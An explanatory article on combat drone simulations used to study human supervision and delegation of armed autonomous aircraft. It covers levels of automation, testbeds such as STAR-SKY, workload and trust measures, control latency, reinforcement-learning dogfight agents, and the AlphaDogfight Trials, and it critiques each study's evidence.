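# Combat Drone Simulations as Testbeds for Human-Agent Autonomy and Delegation

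## What are combat drone simulations, and why use them to study human control?

A combat drone, or unmanned combat aerial vehicle (UCAV), is an aircraft that can carry weapons and has no one aboard. A combat drone simulation is a computer model of an air mission that includes at least one of these aircraft. Air forces use such models to train crews and compare designs. Researchers also use them to study people, by seating an operator or pilot at a console with one or more simulated drones and recording which tasks the person keeps, which go to the software, how quickly the person notices a problem, and what the drones hit. A setup for repeated trials of this kind is called a testbed.

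The software that runs a drone is an agent if it perceives a situation and selects actions towards a goal. An agent can be as simple as a set of rules for following a route or as complex as a neural network trained to dogfight. In either case, someone has to decide what it may do without human approval. If the drone is armed, that decision matters legally and morally, and a small choice in screen design, such as a button that approves an attack or a timer that runs out, can determine it in practice.

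### From steering one aircraft to commanding several

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports that each MQ-1 Predator, an armed drone of the early 2000s, had a crew of three directly controlling it and a support staff many times that number. The paper describes a future aim of having a single operator supervise several drones.

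The US Air Force now pursues a version of that aim with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a programme for semi-autonomous jets that fly with crewed fighters. The person in charge sits in a nearby fighter rather than at a ground station. According to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026), the jets are meant to extend the fighter's sensors and weapons and take on risks its pilot would otherwise face. The Congressional Research Service (2024), which prepares reports for the US Congress, explained that the planned fleet of 1,000 was based on two CCA for each of 500 advanced fighters. That calculation does not show that a pilot in combat can command two drones, or that two is the limit. The Air Force's nearer target is at least 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032, according to Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026).

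The pilot's job in such an arrangement is closer to supervisory control than to remote piloting. Supervisory control means directing and monitoring automated systems intermittently, whereas a remote pilot steers the aircraft continuously from the ground over a data link. Mitchell and colleagues describe supervisory control as a cycle in which the person plans a task, teaches the plan to the computer, monitors what the computer does, intervenes when the plan has run its course or the computer needs help, and learns from the result. They compare the job to that of an air traffic controller, who can handle many aircraft at once because the pilots aboard do the flying.

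Delegation goes a step further by giving an agent a task, with limits, and leaving it to work out how to do it. A pilot who picks ten waypoints for a drone to fly through supervises the drone but has delegated very little. If the pilot instead tells it to watch a stretch of coast, stay north of a certain line and hold fire, the agent chooses the route, the speed and how to use the sensors. The pilot still supervises, but now has to judge a plan that the agent made.

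*The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) "autonomous" in the sense that they can follow orders and take part in complex missions without step-by-step instructions. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* describes a small example from an Air Force flight in October 2026. The pilot of an F-22 fighter sent broad tactical instructions to a single drone, and the software aboard turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

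### Live, virtual and constructive simulation

Military users classify simulations by whether the people and equipment are real. In a live simulation, real people operate real equipment, as when crews fly aircraft against one another and a computer scores the shots. In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated equipment, typically a pilot in a flight simulator. In a constructive simulation, both the people and the equipment are simulated. A researcher sets the starting conditions, runs the model, thousands of times if necessary, and records the results.

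Studies of human control are mostly virtual, with some constructive parts, because researchers need a real person whose behaviour they can observe. The operator at the console is real, while the enemy fighters, the missile batteries and often the operator's own commander are software. Flight tests also mix the categories. Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reported that one of the CCA prototypes had fired a live AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. A drone flown by an agent fits the scheme poorly because none of the three categories covers a simulated pilot in a real aircraft.

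The phrase "human in the loop" causes more trouble, because it has two unrelated uses. A human-in-the-loop simulation is one in which a real person takes part and so affects the outcome. In debates about autonomous weapons, a human in the loop is a person who must start or approve an attack. (Those debates also speak of a human "on the loop", who can call off an attack that the machine has begun, and of weapons with the human "out of the loop" altogether.)

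"Human in the loop" can mean that a person takes part in a simulation or that a person must approve a weapon's shots, so a statement that a trial had "a human in the loop" leaves open whether anybody approved a shot. For example, a researcher can put a pilot in a simulator with drones that fire without anyone's approval. A constructive simulation, in which the people are simulated too, can include a rule that no drone fires until a simulated commander approves.

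### Levels of automation

Researchers use levels of automation to describe how much of a given function the machine performs and how much the person performs. The scale they use most often comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms and set out ten levels. The table paraphrases the version that Mitchell and colleagues applied to drones.

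| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options |
| 3 | The computer cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
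| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts alone, and ignores the person |

Much of the argument about armed drones concerns levels 5 and 6. At level 5, called management by consent, the machine acts only after a person approves. At level 6, called management by exception, it acts unless a person stops it in time. If a drone proposes to attack a truck while its operator is busy with a radio call, a level 5 drone waits for approval, but a level 6 drone attacks if the veto period ends before the operator intervenes. The scale does not specify how long that period must be, so two seconds and two minutes both count as level 6, though few people would regard them as the same degree of control.

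A more basic difficulty is that an aircraft performs many functions, which can be at different levels. For example, a fighter pilot might send a drone to find and destroy a mobile missile launcher. Navigation is at level 7 if the drone detects a radar on the way, flies around it and reports the change of route afterwards. Target selection is at level 3 if the drone's software picks out three vehicles that could be the launcher and leaves the pilot to choose among them. Weapon release is at level 5 if the drone proposes an attack on the chosen vehicle but doesn't fire until the pilot approves.

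No single number describes this drone. Calling it "level 7" would make it sound like a machine that attacks first and reports later, while "level 3" would make it sound like little more than a camera with a search function. An average would be even worse, because it would hide the level for weapon release, which is the setting most people want to know about. If an engineer moved weapon release from level 5 to level 6, the drone would fly and search exactly as before, but the pilot's control over the killing would change a great deal. For this reason, later human-factors work assigns separate levels to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

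The functions also affect one another, so approval at level 5 is only as good as the search that came before it. The pilot in the example approves the attack, but chooses among three vehicles that the software has already selected. If the real launcher was a fourth vehicle that the software discarded, the pilot cannot correct that error by deciding carefully at the moment of release.

Shneiderman (2020) criticizes the single scale from human control to computer automation because it implies that more of one must mean less of the other. He proposes two separate dimensions, so that designers can aim for high levels of both. A drone that flies itself entirely, but shows the pilot what it is about to do and stops on command, could be an example. Experiments would need to test whether a pilot under fire has the time and attention to use such controls.

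No level of automation is best for every task. According to Mitchell and colleagues, with too much automation, people may lose their skills and their situation awareness (perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next), and they find it harder to take over when the machine fails. They add that with too little, people's workload (the mental demand of their tasks) can exceed what their memory and attention can handle under time pressure. It is hard to work out the right balance for a given task by reasoning alone.

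### Why researchers simulate

Safety is the most obvious reason to use simulations. In Mitchell and colleagues' experiment, simulated drones sometimes destroyed friendly targets by mistake. Those mistakes were among the most useful things the researchers recorded, and nobody could responsibly have tried to produce them with live weapons. Simulations also let researchers study rare emergencies safely. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the loss of time that led to a 1999 Predator accident in Bosnia to aircraft icing, an unusual condition that sharply increased the operators' workload. Researchers can simulate icing whenever an experiment requires it.

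Simulations are also cheaper than live flights. The F-22 demonstration of October 2026 involved one fighter, one drone and, according to ExecutiveGov, people from six Air Force organisations. A console study needs computers, software and volunteers, so researchers can afford enough participants and runs to distinguish a real effect from chance.

The same set-up also makes missions repeatable. Every participant can meet the same missile battery at the same place and the same minute of the mission, which researchers can't guarantee on a test range. Participants still vary because they learn, tire and change their minds, so researchers test many of them. Researchers can also change one variable at a time, keeping the rest of the mission constant, and see how it affects the participant.

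Finally, a simulation can contain aircraft that nobody has built. In the early 2000s, when one Predator needed a crew of three, Ruff and colleagues put one person in charge of one, two or four simulated drones. In these trials, which Mitchell and colleagues summarise, they also varied the quality of the decision aid and the level of automation (manual control, management by consent or management by exception). Management by consent gave the best performance and situation awareness, while performance under manual control fell steeply as the number of drones rose.

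In later work the same group kept the number of drones at four and varied the time an operator had to override the computer. Shorter limits increased workload and worsened performance. Performance no longer differed between consent and exception, apparently because operators consistently carried out the computer's announced actions themselves before the time ran out. Although the software was set to level 6, they did not use it that way. The system's specification would not have revealed this behaviour, so the system had to be tested with people.

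Since those trials, the machines used in this line of research have changed more than the questions it studies. In the early 2000s, the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) also paid for studies of how small teams of operators might direct large teams of combat drones. The automation in those studies predates agents that learn air combat by trial and error. Goldston's *CCA Signals a New Era in AI-Driven Air Combat* says the Air Force has worked on AI-enabled fighters for more than a decade, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* describes a decade of projects that tested autonomy software and upgradable aircraft and fed into CCA. Airforce Technology names two of them: DARPA's Air Combat Evolution, which set out to demonstrate human-machine collaboration in dogfights, and the Air Force's Skyborg, which developed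 common control software for different drones. Goldston estimates that CCA will spend more in its first two years than its six precursors together spent in ten. In June 2026, the Air Force ordered the first production aircraft from General Atomics and Anduril and opened a separate contest for the agents that will fly them, an arrangement it calls "software sold separately". Military Times reported that six companies may compete, that three of them began work immediately, and that the Air Force expects to name a primary supplier by summer 2027.

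## What does a testbed contain, and what does it measure?

A testbed for studying human control has seven main parts: a flight model, simulated sensors and weapons, opponents, agent software, an operator interface, scripted events and a data log. An error in any of them can change the result of an experiment, and researchers can easily mistake that change for a finding about people.

STAR-SKY is a recent testbed, a flight simulator for studying how a pilot and an AI agent can share the work of an air mission. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) introduced it with a small preliminary study. The team came from the French defence company Thales, the research centre of the French air force academy and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The participant flies a simulated Rafale, a French crewed fighter, and has to destroy several ground targets, refuel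 in the air after the second strike and land at a set base, while avoiding no-fly zones, a neutral country's airspace and surface-to-air missiles. A simulated drone supplies information that the participant uses to mark up a map.

### The parts, and what an error in each would do

The flight model is the set of equations that computes how an aircraft responds to commands from a pilot or agent. If a simulated drone turns more tightly than a real one could, it will dodge missiles that should have hit it, and the experiment will understate how often a person has to step in. In STAR-SKY, the agent can take over the altitude and heading of the pilot's own aircraft, so that aircraft's handling matters too. If the simulated Rafale is harder to hold level than the real one, the experiment will overstate how much an autopilot helps.

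The sensor and weapon models determine what each aircraft can detect, how often it mistakes one object for another, and whether a missile hits. If a drone's camera never confuses a bus with a missile launcher, operators who approve every target without looking will score as well as operators who check, and researchers studying careless approval will find that it does no harm. Weapon accuracy affects scores more directly, since raising a missile's chance of hitting from 60% to 90% improves everyone's results even if nobody behaves differently.

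Opponents can follow a fixed script or react to what the participant does. Scripted opponents make trials easy to compare, but participants learn the opponents' positions and by the third flight may be choosing good routes more from memory than from judgement. STAR-SKY keeps the same scenario for every flight and changes details such as map coordinates, call signs and radio frequencies. Reactive opponents are harder to memorise, but trials are harder to compare because each participant faces a different fight.

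The agent software can be simple. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) describes the MIX testbed, an older simulator for unmanned vehicles. Its agents keep the vehicles spaced apart, propose route changes, or carry out a function once the operator authorises it. STAR, the system behind STAR-SKY, is designed to do more. It is meant to combine data from many sensors, identify which tasks the person and the agent can each do and where they depend on each other, and use machine learning to predict which of them should take a given task. The design also allows the agent to take control without waiting for the pilot when time is very short. The agent Paul and colleagues used in their pilot study was simplified and only made recommendations.

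Researchers also need to know how often their agent is right on the missions participants fly. If they believe it is right 90% of the time but it is right only 70% of the time, participants who judge it accurately and hesitate to follow it will seem too suspicious.

The operator interface is everything the participant sees, hears and touches. A badly placed "accept" button can add a second to every approval, and a researcher might mistake that delay for reluctance. If two levels of automation use different screens, the experiment compares the screens as well as the automation.

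Scripted events are those the researcher plans in advance, such as a missile battery switching on, a data link failing or the agent giving bad advice. If the bad advice arrives during a quiet stretch in one condition and during refuelling in another, the difference in how people respond may come from the timing alone. If events arrive every two minutes, participants start to wait for them and look more alert than a crew on a long patrol would be.

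The data log is the time-stamped record of all this. In STAR-SKY, researchers have to line up the flight data with readings from a smartwatch, a chest strap, a small radar that detects breathing and heartbeat, and a forehead sensor that tracks blood oxygen in the front of the brain. If two of the clocks differ by two seconds, a pilot's heart rate can seem to rise before the missile warning that caused it. Missing data is worse because researchers can't recover it afterwards. If the log records when a pilot accepted a recommendation but not when it appeared, they can't tell how long the pilot thought about it.

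### How realistic does a testbed have to be?

Fidelity is how closely a simulation reproduces a stated feature of the real system or situation. Physical fidelity concerns how the simulator looks, sounds and feels. *The continuum of simulator-based maritime training and education* defines functional fidelity as whether the simulator works like the real equipment. *A Framework for the Testing and Validation of Simulated Environments* (Harris, Bird and colleagues, 2020) defines psychological fidelity as how closely a simulation's demands on perception and thought match those of the real task.

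A simulator can be realistic in one respect and unrealistic in another. *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety* gives the example of chicken breast, which medical teachers use to teach doctors to guide a needle into a blood vessel with ultrasound. The chicken looks nothing like a patient, but it has the physical properties the exercise needs. Harris and colleagues add that people usually call a simulation "high fidelity" because it has detailed graphics, but the label only makes sense in relation to a research question.

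How realistic a testbed must be depends on what it is meant to test. A flat map with four symbols can be enough to test whether an operator supervising four drones notices that one has left its search area while the operator is answering a radio message. The messages must come as often as they would on a real mission, and the drone's departure must be no easier to see. MAUVE, in which one operator supervises several drones, is a testbed of this simpler kind. The same map cannot test whether a pilot can take back control of a jet in a steep turn, because that depends on how the aircraft responds to the stick and how quickly the pilot can tell which way is up, and the map shows neither. Experiments that combine flying with commanding drones therefore need something closer to a cockpit, such as the Bundeswehr's fast-jet simulator.

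Asking pilots whether a simulator feels realistic is a weak test of whether it suits its purpose. Harris and colleagues recommend checking whether experts outperform novices in it, and whether people look at the same things as they do in the real task. In one study they cite, surgeons made shorter and more frequent glances in a real operation than in a virtual one, perhaps because the real one had more distractions and stress. Paul and colleagues report no such comparison for STAR-SKY.

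### The usual measures

A mission score combines results such as targets destroyed, time taken and rules broken. It depends on the weights the researcher chooses. If destroying a target earns ten points and violating a no-fly zone loses one, a reckless pilot can outscore a careful one. Luck also affects the score, since a good decision can end in a missed shot.

Response time is the time from an event to the participant's first relevant action. Researchers have to decide how to count people who never respond, because leaving them out makes the group look faster than it was. Errors include failures to act, such as missing a warning, and wrong actions, such as attacking a friendly vehicle. Error counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many chances participants had to make each error.

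The standard tool for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. Participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. NASA's manual defines the overall score as a weighted average of these six ratings. To get the weights, researchers show the participant all 15 possible pairs of the six items and ask which item in each pair contributed more to the workload. An item's weight is the number of times the participant picks it.

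For example, a drone operator might give these answers, on scales from 0 to 100 where a higher number means more load:

| Item | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 |
| Frustration | 30 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 0 |

Multiplying each rating by its weight, adding the results and dividing by 15 gives about 65. Many researchers skip the weights and take a simple average, which here is 50. The "TLX scores" in two studies can therefore be different measures. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) argues for the weighted version because it gives more insight and adds only a reasonable burden for participants.

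In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, Hart (2006) surveyed 550 studies that used or reviewed the index, and explained that people fill it in during a task or immediately afterwards. A single rating at the end can hide short peaks in workload. An operator who was idle for nine minutes and overwhelmed for one may report moderate workload, even though the mistakes happened in that one minute.

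Situation-awareness probes test what the participant knows. In the best-known method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions such as "Which drone has the least fuel?" or "Which missile battery will you reach next?" They then check the answers against the log. The interruptions disturb the mission, and participants can learn from the questions what to watch for. A less disruptive alternative is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), in which people rate their own awareness and the demands of the situation. These ratings can miss gaps in awareness, because a pilot who has overlooked a missile battery doesn't know it.

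Trust questionnaires ask how far participants agree with statements such as "I trust the agent". Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, warn that newcomers to the field often write their own questions without checking that the answers measure trust. They also point out that trust is relevant only when a person is unsure how the machine will perform and has something to lose. A testbed with a flawless agent, or one in which failure has no consequences, gives participants little need for trust.

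Reliance is how much a person actually leaves to the machine. Researchers measure it from the log by how often a participant accepts the agent's advice, how long the agent stays in control, or how often the participant changes an answer after the agent disagrees. Reliance and reported trust usually rise and fall together, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, but the strength of the link varies widely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites two studies in which trust and reliance diverged. In one, people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability did not match how much they used it. The other found the same kind of mismatch among people answering comprehension questions with a chatbot's help.

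Such gaps have ordinary causes. A pilot with no time to check may accept advice from an agent they distrust, while another accepts the same advice because they think the agent is excellent, and the log records the same button press for both. *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* notes that questionnaire ratings collected after a task can miss rapid changes in trust during it, and that the task's outcome can influence the ratings.

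Suppose a pilot accepts all ten of an agent's route recommendations and destroys every target, but the last route passes within range of a missile battery, which fires and happens to miss. The mission score is perfect, reliance is 100%, and the pilot, pleased with the result, reports high trust. A researcher who had only the score would count the trial as a success. Pausing the simulation just before the launch to question the pilot would have shown that the pilot did not know about the battery. To assess trust calibration, including whether the pilot relied on the agent too much, the researcher also needs a record of when the agent was right.

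### What the STAR-SKY pilot study found

Participants in the STAR-SKY study had two ten-minute training sessions and then flew six missions. In the reference condition, they flew without assistance. In the manual condition, they could switch on a simple autopilot for altitude and heading. In the dynamic condition, the agent recommended taking over and the pilot could accept or refuse, which is management by consent applied to steering the aircraft. The descriptions of the conditions include no handover of weapon release, so the results provide no direct evidence about control over attacks.

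After each flight, participants filled in the NASA-TLX, SART and a stress questionnaire. Paul and colleagues published these averages:

| Measure | Reference | Manual | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 64.37% | 81.25% | 88.75% |
| Time (minutes) | 10.44 | 10.50 | 9.25 |
| Missed strikes | 33.33% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, out of 20) | 14.37 | 13.37 | 12.62 |
| Alertness (out of 5) | 2.75 | 3 | 4.37 |
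| Situation complexity (SART, out of 20) | 14.4 | 12.8 | 11.62 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that more autonomy improved performance and reduced mental load. The averages support this, but the study provides too little evidence to establish it. The paper doesn't report the number of participants, whether they were qualified pilots, how much their results varied, or any significance tests.

The averages all fit eight flights per condition, perhaps four people flying each condition twice, but this is inferred from the arithmetic, and larger multiples of eight would also fit. If there were eight flights with three targets each, participants missed 8 of 24 strikes without help, 3 with the autopilot and 2 with the agent, so the agent and the autopilot differed by one strike. Even a gap as large as the one between 8 misses and 2 would occur by chance about 7% of the time, assuming each strike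 is independent. A study would need about 840 strikes per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the autopilot's 12.5% miss rate and the agent's 8.3% at the usual 5% threshold.

The order of the flights is a problem that more participants would not solve. The published sequence is reference, manual, dynamic, repeated once, so the dynamic flights came on average two places later than the reference flights. People who are still learning a simulator tend to do better on later flights whatever the agent does. Paul and colleagues say that repeating each condition helps to manage learning effects, but they publish only averages over both rounds, so readers can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of assistance. Giving different participants different orders would remove most of this problem.

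The dynamic agent could also fly the aircraft on to its next goal, which the autopilot could not. The better results might come from that ability rather than from the agent's recommendations. The paper doesn't report how often pilots accepted those recommendations, which would help settle the question. Paul and colleagues suggest measuring the share of takeovers in future work.

The measures in the table also did not all improve with the autopilot. Missed strikes fell from a third to an eighth, but flights took no less time. The SART figures cover only how complex the situation seemed. A mission may seem simpler because the pilot understands it better, or because the agent is handling things the pilot has stopped following, and those are very different outcomes for human control.

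A pilot study of this size can support more practical conclusions. It suggests that people can learn and fly the mission in a short session while researchers collect their measures. But if participants with the agent already hit more than 90% of their targets, the mission may be too easy to reveal further improvement in the next study.

### What military experts asked for

*Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of military experts on what a testbed for human-AI teams should contain. The researchers worked for Sonalysts, a company that was planning its own testbed, and invited 13 fellow employees with military backgrounds and command-and-control experience. Twelve completed the survey. It covered joint command across air, land, sea, space and cyberspace, so it bears on combat drones only by analogy.

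The experts cared more about the demands of the task than about simulating a realistic war. Their suggested scenarios included capture the flag, wilderness search and rescue, and air and missile defence. They wanted the task to include too much incoming data, some of it irrelevant, and decisions under time pressure that require several teams to coordinate. They also wanted researchers to measure how quickly and how well a team chose a course of action, and whether important messages reached the right person in time. Some asked for measures of workload, fatigue and situation awareness as well.

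The experts rated agent behaviors on a five-point scale of agreement. They gave the highest rating, 4.67, to keeping teammates informed of progress and changes, followed by 4.50 for accepting guidance as priorities change. Watching for conditions in which the agent is likely to fail and warning people not to rely on it received 4.25. STAR-SKY's pilot study did not test such warnings, but Paul and colleagues propose measuring warnings before a change of control in future.

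The twelve experts disagreed about whether operators should see feedback on their performance during a trial, and four opposed it. They also disagreed about whether people and agents should be able to swap roles, and the most common answer was no. One expert wrote that decisions about weapons must always have a human component.

These ratings are weak evidence of what armed forces need. All twelve people worked for the company that wrote the questions, and they rated features that its researchers already expected to matter. Five said they did not know how the joint command teams were organised, and most had little or no experience with autonomous agents. With so few people, small differences in the ratings mean very little. If one person had answered 1 instead of 5 for a feature, that feature's average would have dropped by 0.33, more than the gap between the averages for accepting guidance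 and warning of failure.

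## How do the simulated aircraft decide what to do?

Remote piloting works badly in a dogfight because the operator sees out-of-date information and every command arrives late. This delay is a strong reason to put an agent aboard the aircraft, and a simulation of such an aircraft needs an agent too.

### What delay does in a dogfight

*Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, a 2022 study by retired US Air Force colonel Thirtyacre, measured how control delay affects fighter pilots. In a virtual-reality simulator, 29 pilots each flew 12 one-on-one fights against a computer-controlled opponent. Thirtyacre inserted a delay of 0 to 1.25 seconds between the pilot's controls and the aircraft, without telling the pilots its length. Half the fights began head-on at 450 knots and half side by side at 250 knots. He scored the pilot's position from -1, directly in front of the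 opponent, to 1, directly behind and pointing at it.

When the delay rose from zero to 1.25 seconds, the average score fell by 0.41 in the high-speed fights and 0.47 in the low-speed ones. Pilots rolled past the angle they wanted and corrected too late. At 0.75 seconds and above, the late throttle and speed brakes also caused large swings in speed. A delay of 0.25 seconds made no significant difference, and many pilots didn't notice it. In preliminary tests at 1.5 seconds and above, pilots often flew into the ground. Thirtyacre concluded that delays up to 0.25 seconds are acceptable for a manually controlled aircraft and delays above 1.25 seconds are not.

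A satellite link can't meet the lower limit. Thirtyacre puts its one-way delay at 0.25 to 1 second, so a round trip takes 0.5 to 2 seconds. Two jets approaching head-on at 450 knots each get about 1,900 feet closer in 1.25 seconds. *The Reliability of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Performance under Communication Loss* (2025), a simulation study, reports that flight performance deteriorated drastically as delay grew or the link became less available.

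The pilots in the 2022 experiment still held a positional advantage on average with a delay of 1.25 seconds, but they had the better aircraft. They pulled up to 11 g, while their opponent never exceeded 7.3 g. Thirtyacre expects that in an even match, the same loss of score would leave the delayed pilot on the defensive. He measured only position and left out weapons and sensors.

His results concern flying by hand. A one-second delay can ruin a roll correction, but it matters much less for an order such as "stay north of this line". An agent aboard the aircraft can make the roll correction immediately while the person gives the less urgent orders. The agent can still make mistakes if its sensor data arrives late or its sensors are jammed.

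### Scripts, planners and learned agents

The simplest agents follow rules that a programmer wrote. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes several that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built as practice opponents for a dogfighting contest. The most basic flew straight and level. A better one headed for its opponent at full speed if the opponent was more than 10 miles away and less than 60 degrees off its nose. The most advanced scripted agents used a finite-state machine, which is a list of situations with a response to each. For example, if an opponent closed in from behind, the agent could slow sharply so the opponent flew past.

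Researchers can read a script and find the rule that made an aircraft turn, which makes scripted agents useful in controlled experiments. But a script handles only the situations its programmer foresaw, and an opponent who works out a rule can exploit it repeatedly.

A planning agent uses a model of how aircraft move to predict the outcome of each of several manoeuvres. It scores these outcomes, picks the manoeuvre with the best score, and plans again as the fight changes. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) traces research on automated air combat back to the 1950s and reviews planners that use optimisation or game theory.

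Choosing a manoeuvre is difficult because there are so many possible futures. If two aircraft each have seven manoeuvres to choose from, looking five moves ahead means considering about 280 million sequences. Planners often simplify the aircraft or the choices so that they can choose a move in time. They have more time for slower problems, such as dividing a pilot's tasks among several drones.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Designers must decide what earns the reward, but they don't have to write down the right manoeuvre for each situation. The categories can overlap. For example, Pope and colleagues mention a 2016 agent that combined approximate "fuzzy" rules with an evolutionary search for good versions of them and beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons school in simulation.

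### How reinforcement learning works

At each step, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a reward. The policy is the function that turns observations into actions, and in current air combat agents it is usually a neural network.

Pope and colleagues built an agent of this kind for the defence company Lockheed Martin. The agent's observations included its own position, speed, orientation and fuel, and its opponent's position, speed, orientation and remaining health. Fifty times per simulated second, it chose new settings for the throttle and the three controls that roll, pitch and turn the aircraft.

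The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole fight, with later rewards counting for less. This total is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward at the next step, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly future rewards lose value. Chance and the opponent's moves affect the result, so training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of G, its average over many possible fights.

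Lockheed's agent used a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, so a reward of 10 that arrives 100 steps later counts as 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 3.7. At 50 steps a second, a reward loses half its value with every 1.4 seconds of delay.

The contest rewarded agents only for damage. To damage the opponent, an agent had to point its aircraft's nose almost exactly at it from between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was (3,000 − d) / 2,500, which is 1 at 500 feet and 0.4 at 2,000 feet. An untrained agent making random movements would hardly ever cause damage, so it would have almost nothing to learn from.

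The team therefore added smaller rewards for steps towards a good shot, such as pointing at the opponent or getting behind it, and penalties for flying too low or into the opponent's line of fire. This technique is called reward shaping. The agent trained first against easy opponents, then against harder ones, including earlier versions of itself. The training method also rewarded varied actions, so that the agent would keep exploring after it found one manoeuvre that worked.

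### One policy picks the tactic and others fly it

Dogfights require some decisions many times a second and others less often. Lockheed's team divided them between two layers. The lower layer had three policies for flying the aircraft: one manoeuvred into position behind the opponent, one took aggressive shots at close range, and one took more cautious shots and avoided return fire at all distances. The upper layer was a policy selector that chose 10 times a second which of the three to use.

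The selector used the same γ of 0.99 but made a fifth as many choices per second. The value of a future reward therefore halved with about every seven seconds of delay, compared with every 1.4 seconds for the flying policies. This meant the selector could take into account consequences too far in the future to matter much to the flying policies.

Pope and colleagues trained the flying policies for up to a month, froze them, and then trained the selector for up to a week. Against every opponent they tested, the agent with the selector won at least as often as the best flying policy did alone. The hierarchy also makes the agent easier for a supervisor to follow, since "switched to aggressive shooting" is easier to understand than 50 control settings a second, though the supervisor still can't tell from this why the selector switched.

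The team also found that identical networks produced slightly different outputs on different graphics processors. The differences were around 0.000001, but they compounded 50 times a second and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team fixed this by cutting off the later decimal places of the agent's inputs and outputs. Without this fix, a researcher who changed computers halfway through a human-factors experiment could test later participants with an agent that flies differently.

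### AlphaDogfight, 2019-2020

Lockheed's agent competed in the AlphaDogfight Trials, which DARPA organised as a preliminary to its Air Combat Evolution programme. Eight teams built agents to fly a simulated F-16 in one-on-one gun fights. In November 2019 and January 2020, they faced the Applied Physics Laboratory's agents. The final took place online from 18 to 20 August 2020. The teams flew against the laboratory's agents on the first day and one another's on the second, and the best four played a knockout on the third.

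Heron Systems, which was not a traditional defence contractor, beat Lockheed in the last round by 16 kills to 4. Its agent then won all five simulated dogfights against an F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, who had graduated from the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course. According to DeMay and colleagues, the agent scored quick kills as the two aircraft met, and Banger survived those early passes only in the fifth fight. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the course 5-0.

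If Heron's agent and Banger had been evenly matched, the agent would have won five in a row about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But a match against one pilot cannot show how the agent would do against fighter pilots in general.

The rules of the simulation also helped the agent, which received its opponent's exact position, speed and orientation without the gaps and errors of real sensors. The laboratory designed Banger's headset display to give him matching information, but he had to read and interpret it, while the agent received the numbers directly. DeMay and colleagues list this perfect information among the contest's unrealistic features.

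The gun was unrealistic too. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, an aircraft did damage by holding a narrow, 3,000-foot cone on its target, so the agent never had to learn when to pull a trigger. The simulation also omitted the safety "bubble" that training rules place around each aircraft. In The War Zone, a Navy squadron commander singled out the agent's accurate gun attacks from the front, and noted that pilots practise dogfighting under rules that keep crews and aircraft safe. Banger used tactics from that kind of training, but the contest didn't enforce its rules.

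Lockheed's agent had two shooting policies whose reward had no term for being behind the opponent, so they learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

Banger's chair stayed still during turns that would have put severe physical strain on him in a real F-16. This may have helped him, but it also removed the sensations pilots use to judge what their aircraft is doing.

Dan Javorsek, DARPA's programme manager, warned in Verdict that the agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artefact" that the organisers had not considered. Fortune (2020) cautioned that winning under such controlled conditions did not mean the agent could beat a human in real combat. DARPA (2020) planned to move to real aircraft and measure pilots' trust there. Learned agents have since flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, although *Training Environment for High Performance* (2025) notes that the aircraft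 does not integrate real-world sensors or uncooperative opponents.

AlphaDogfight is good evidence that an agent can learn to manoeuvre and aim in a simulated close-range fight. It provides almost no evidence about human control, because every fight had a single target that was always hostile, and nobody gave the agent orders once the fight had begun.

### Longer ranges and larger teams

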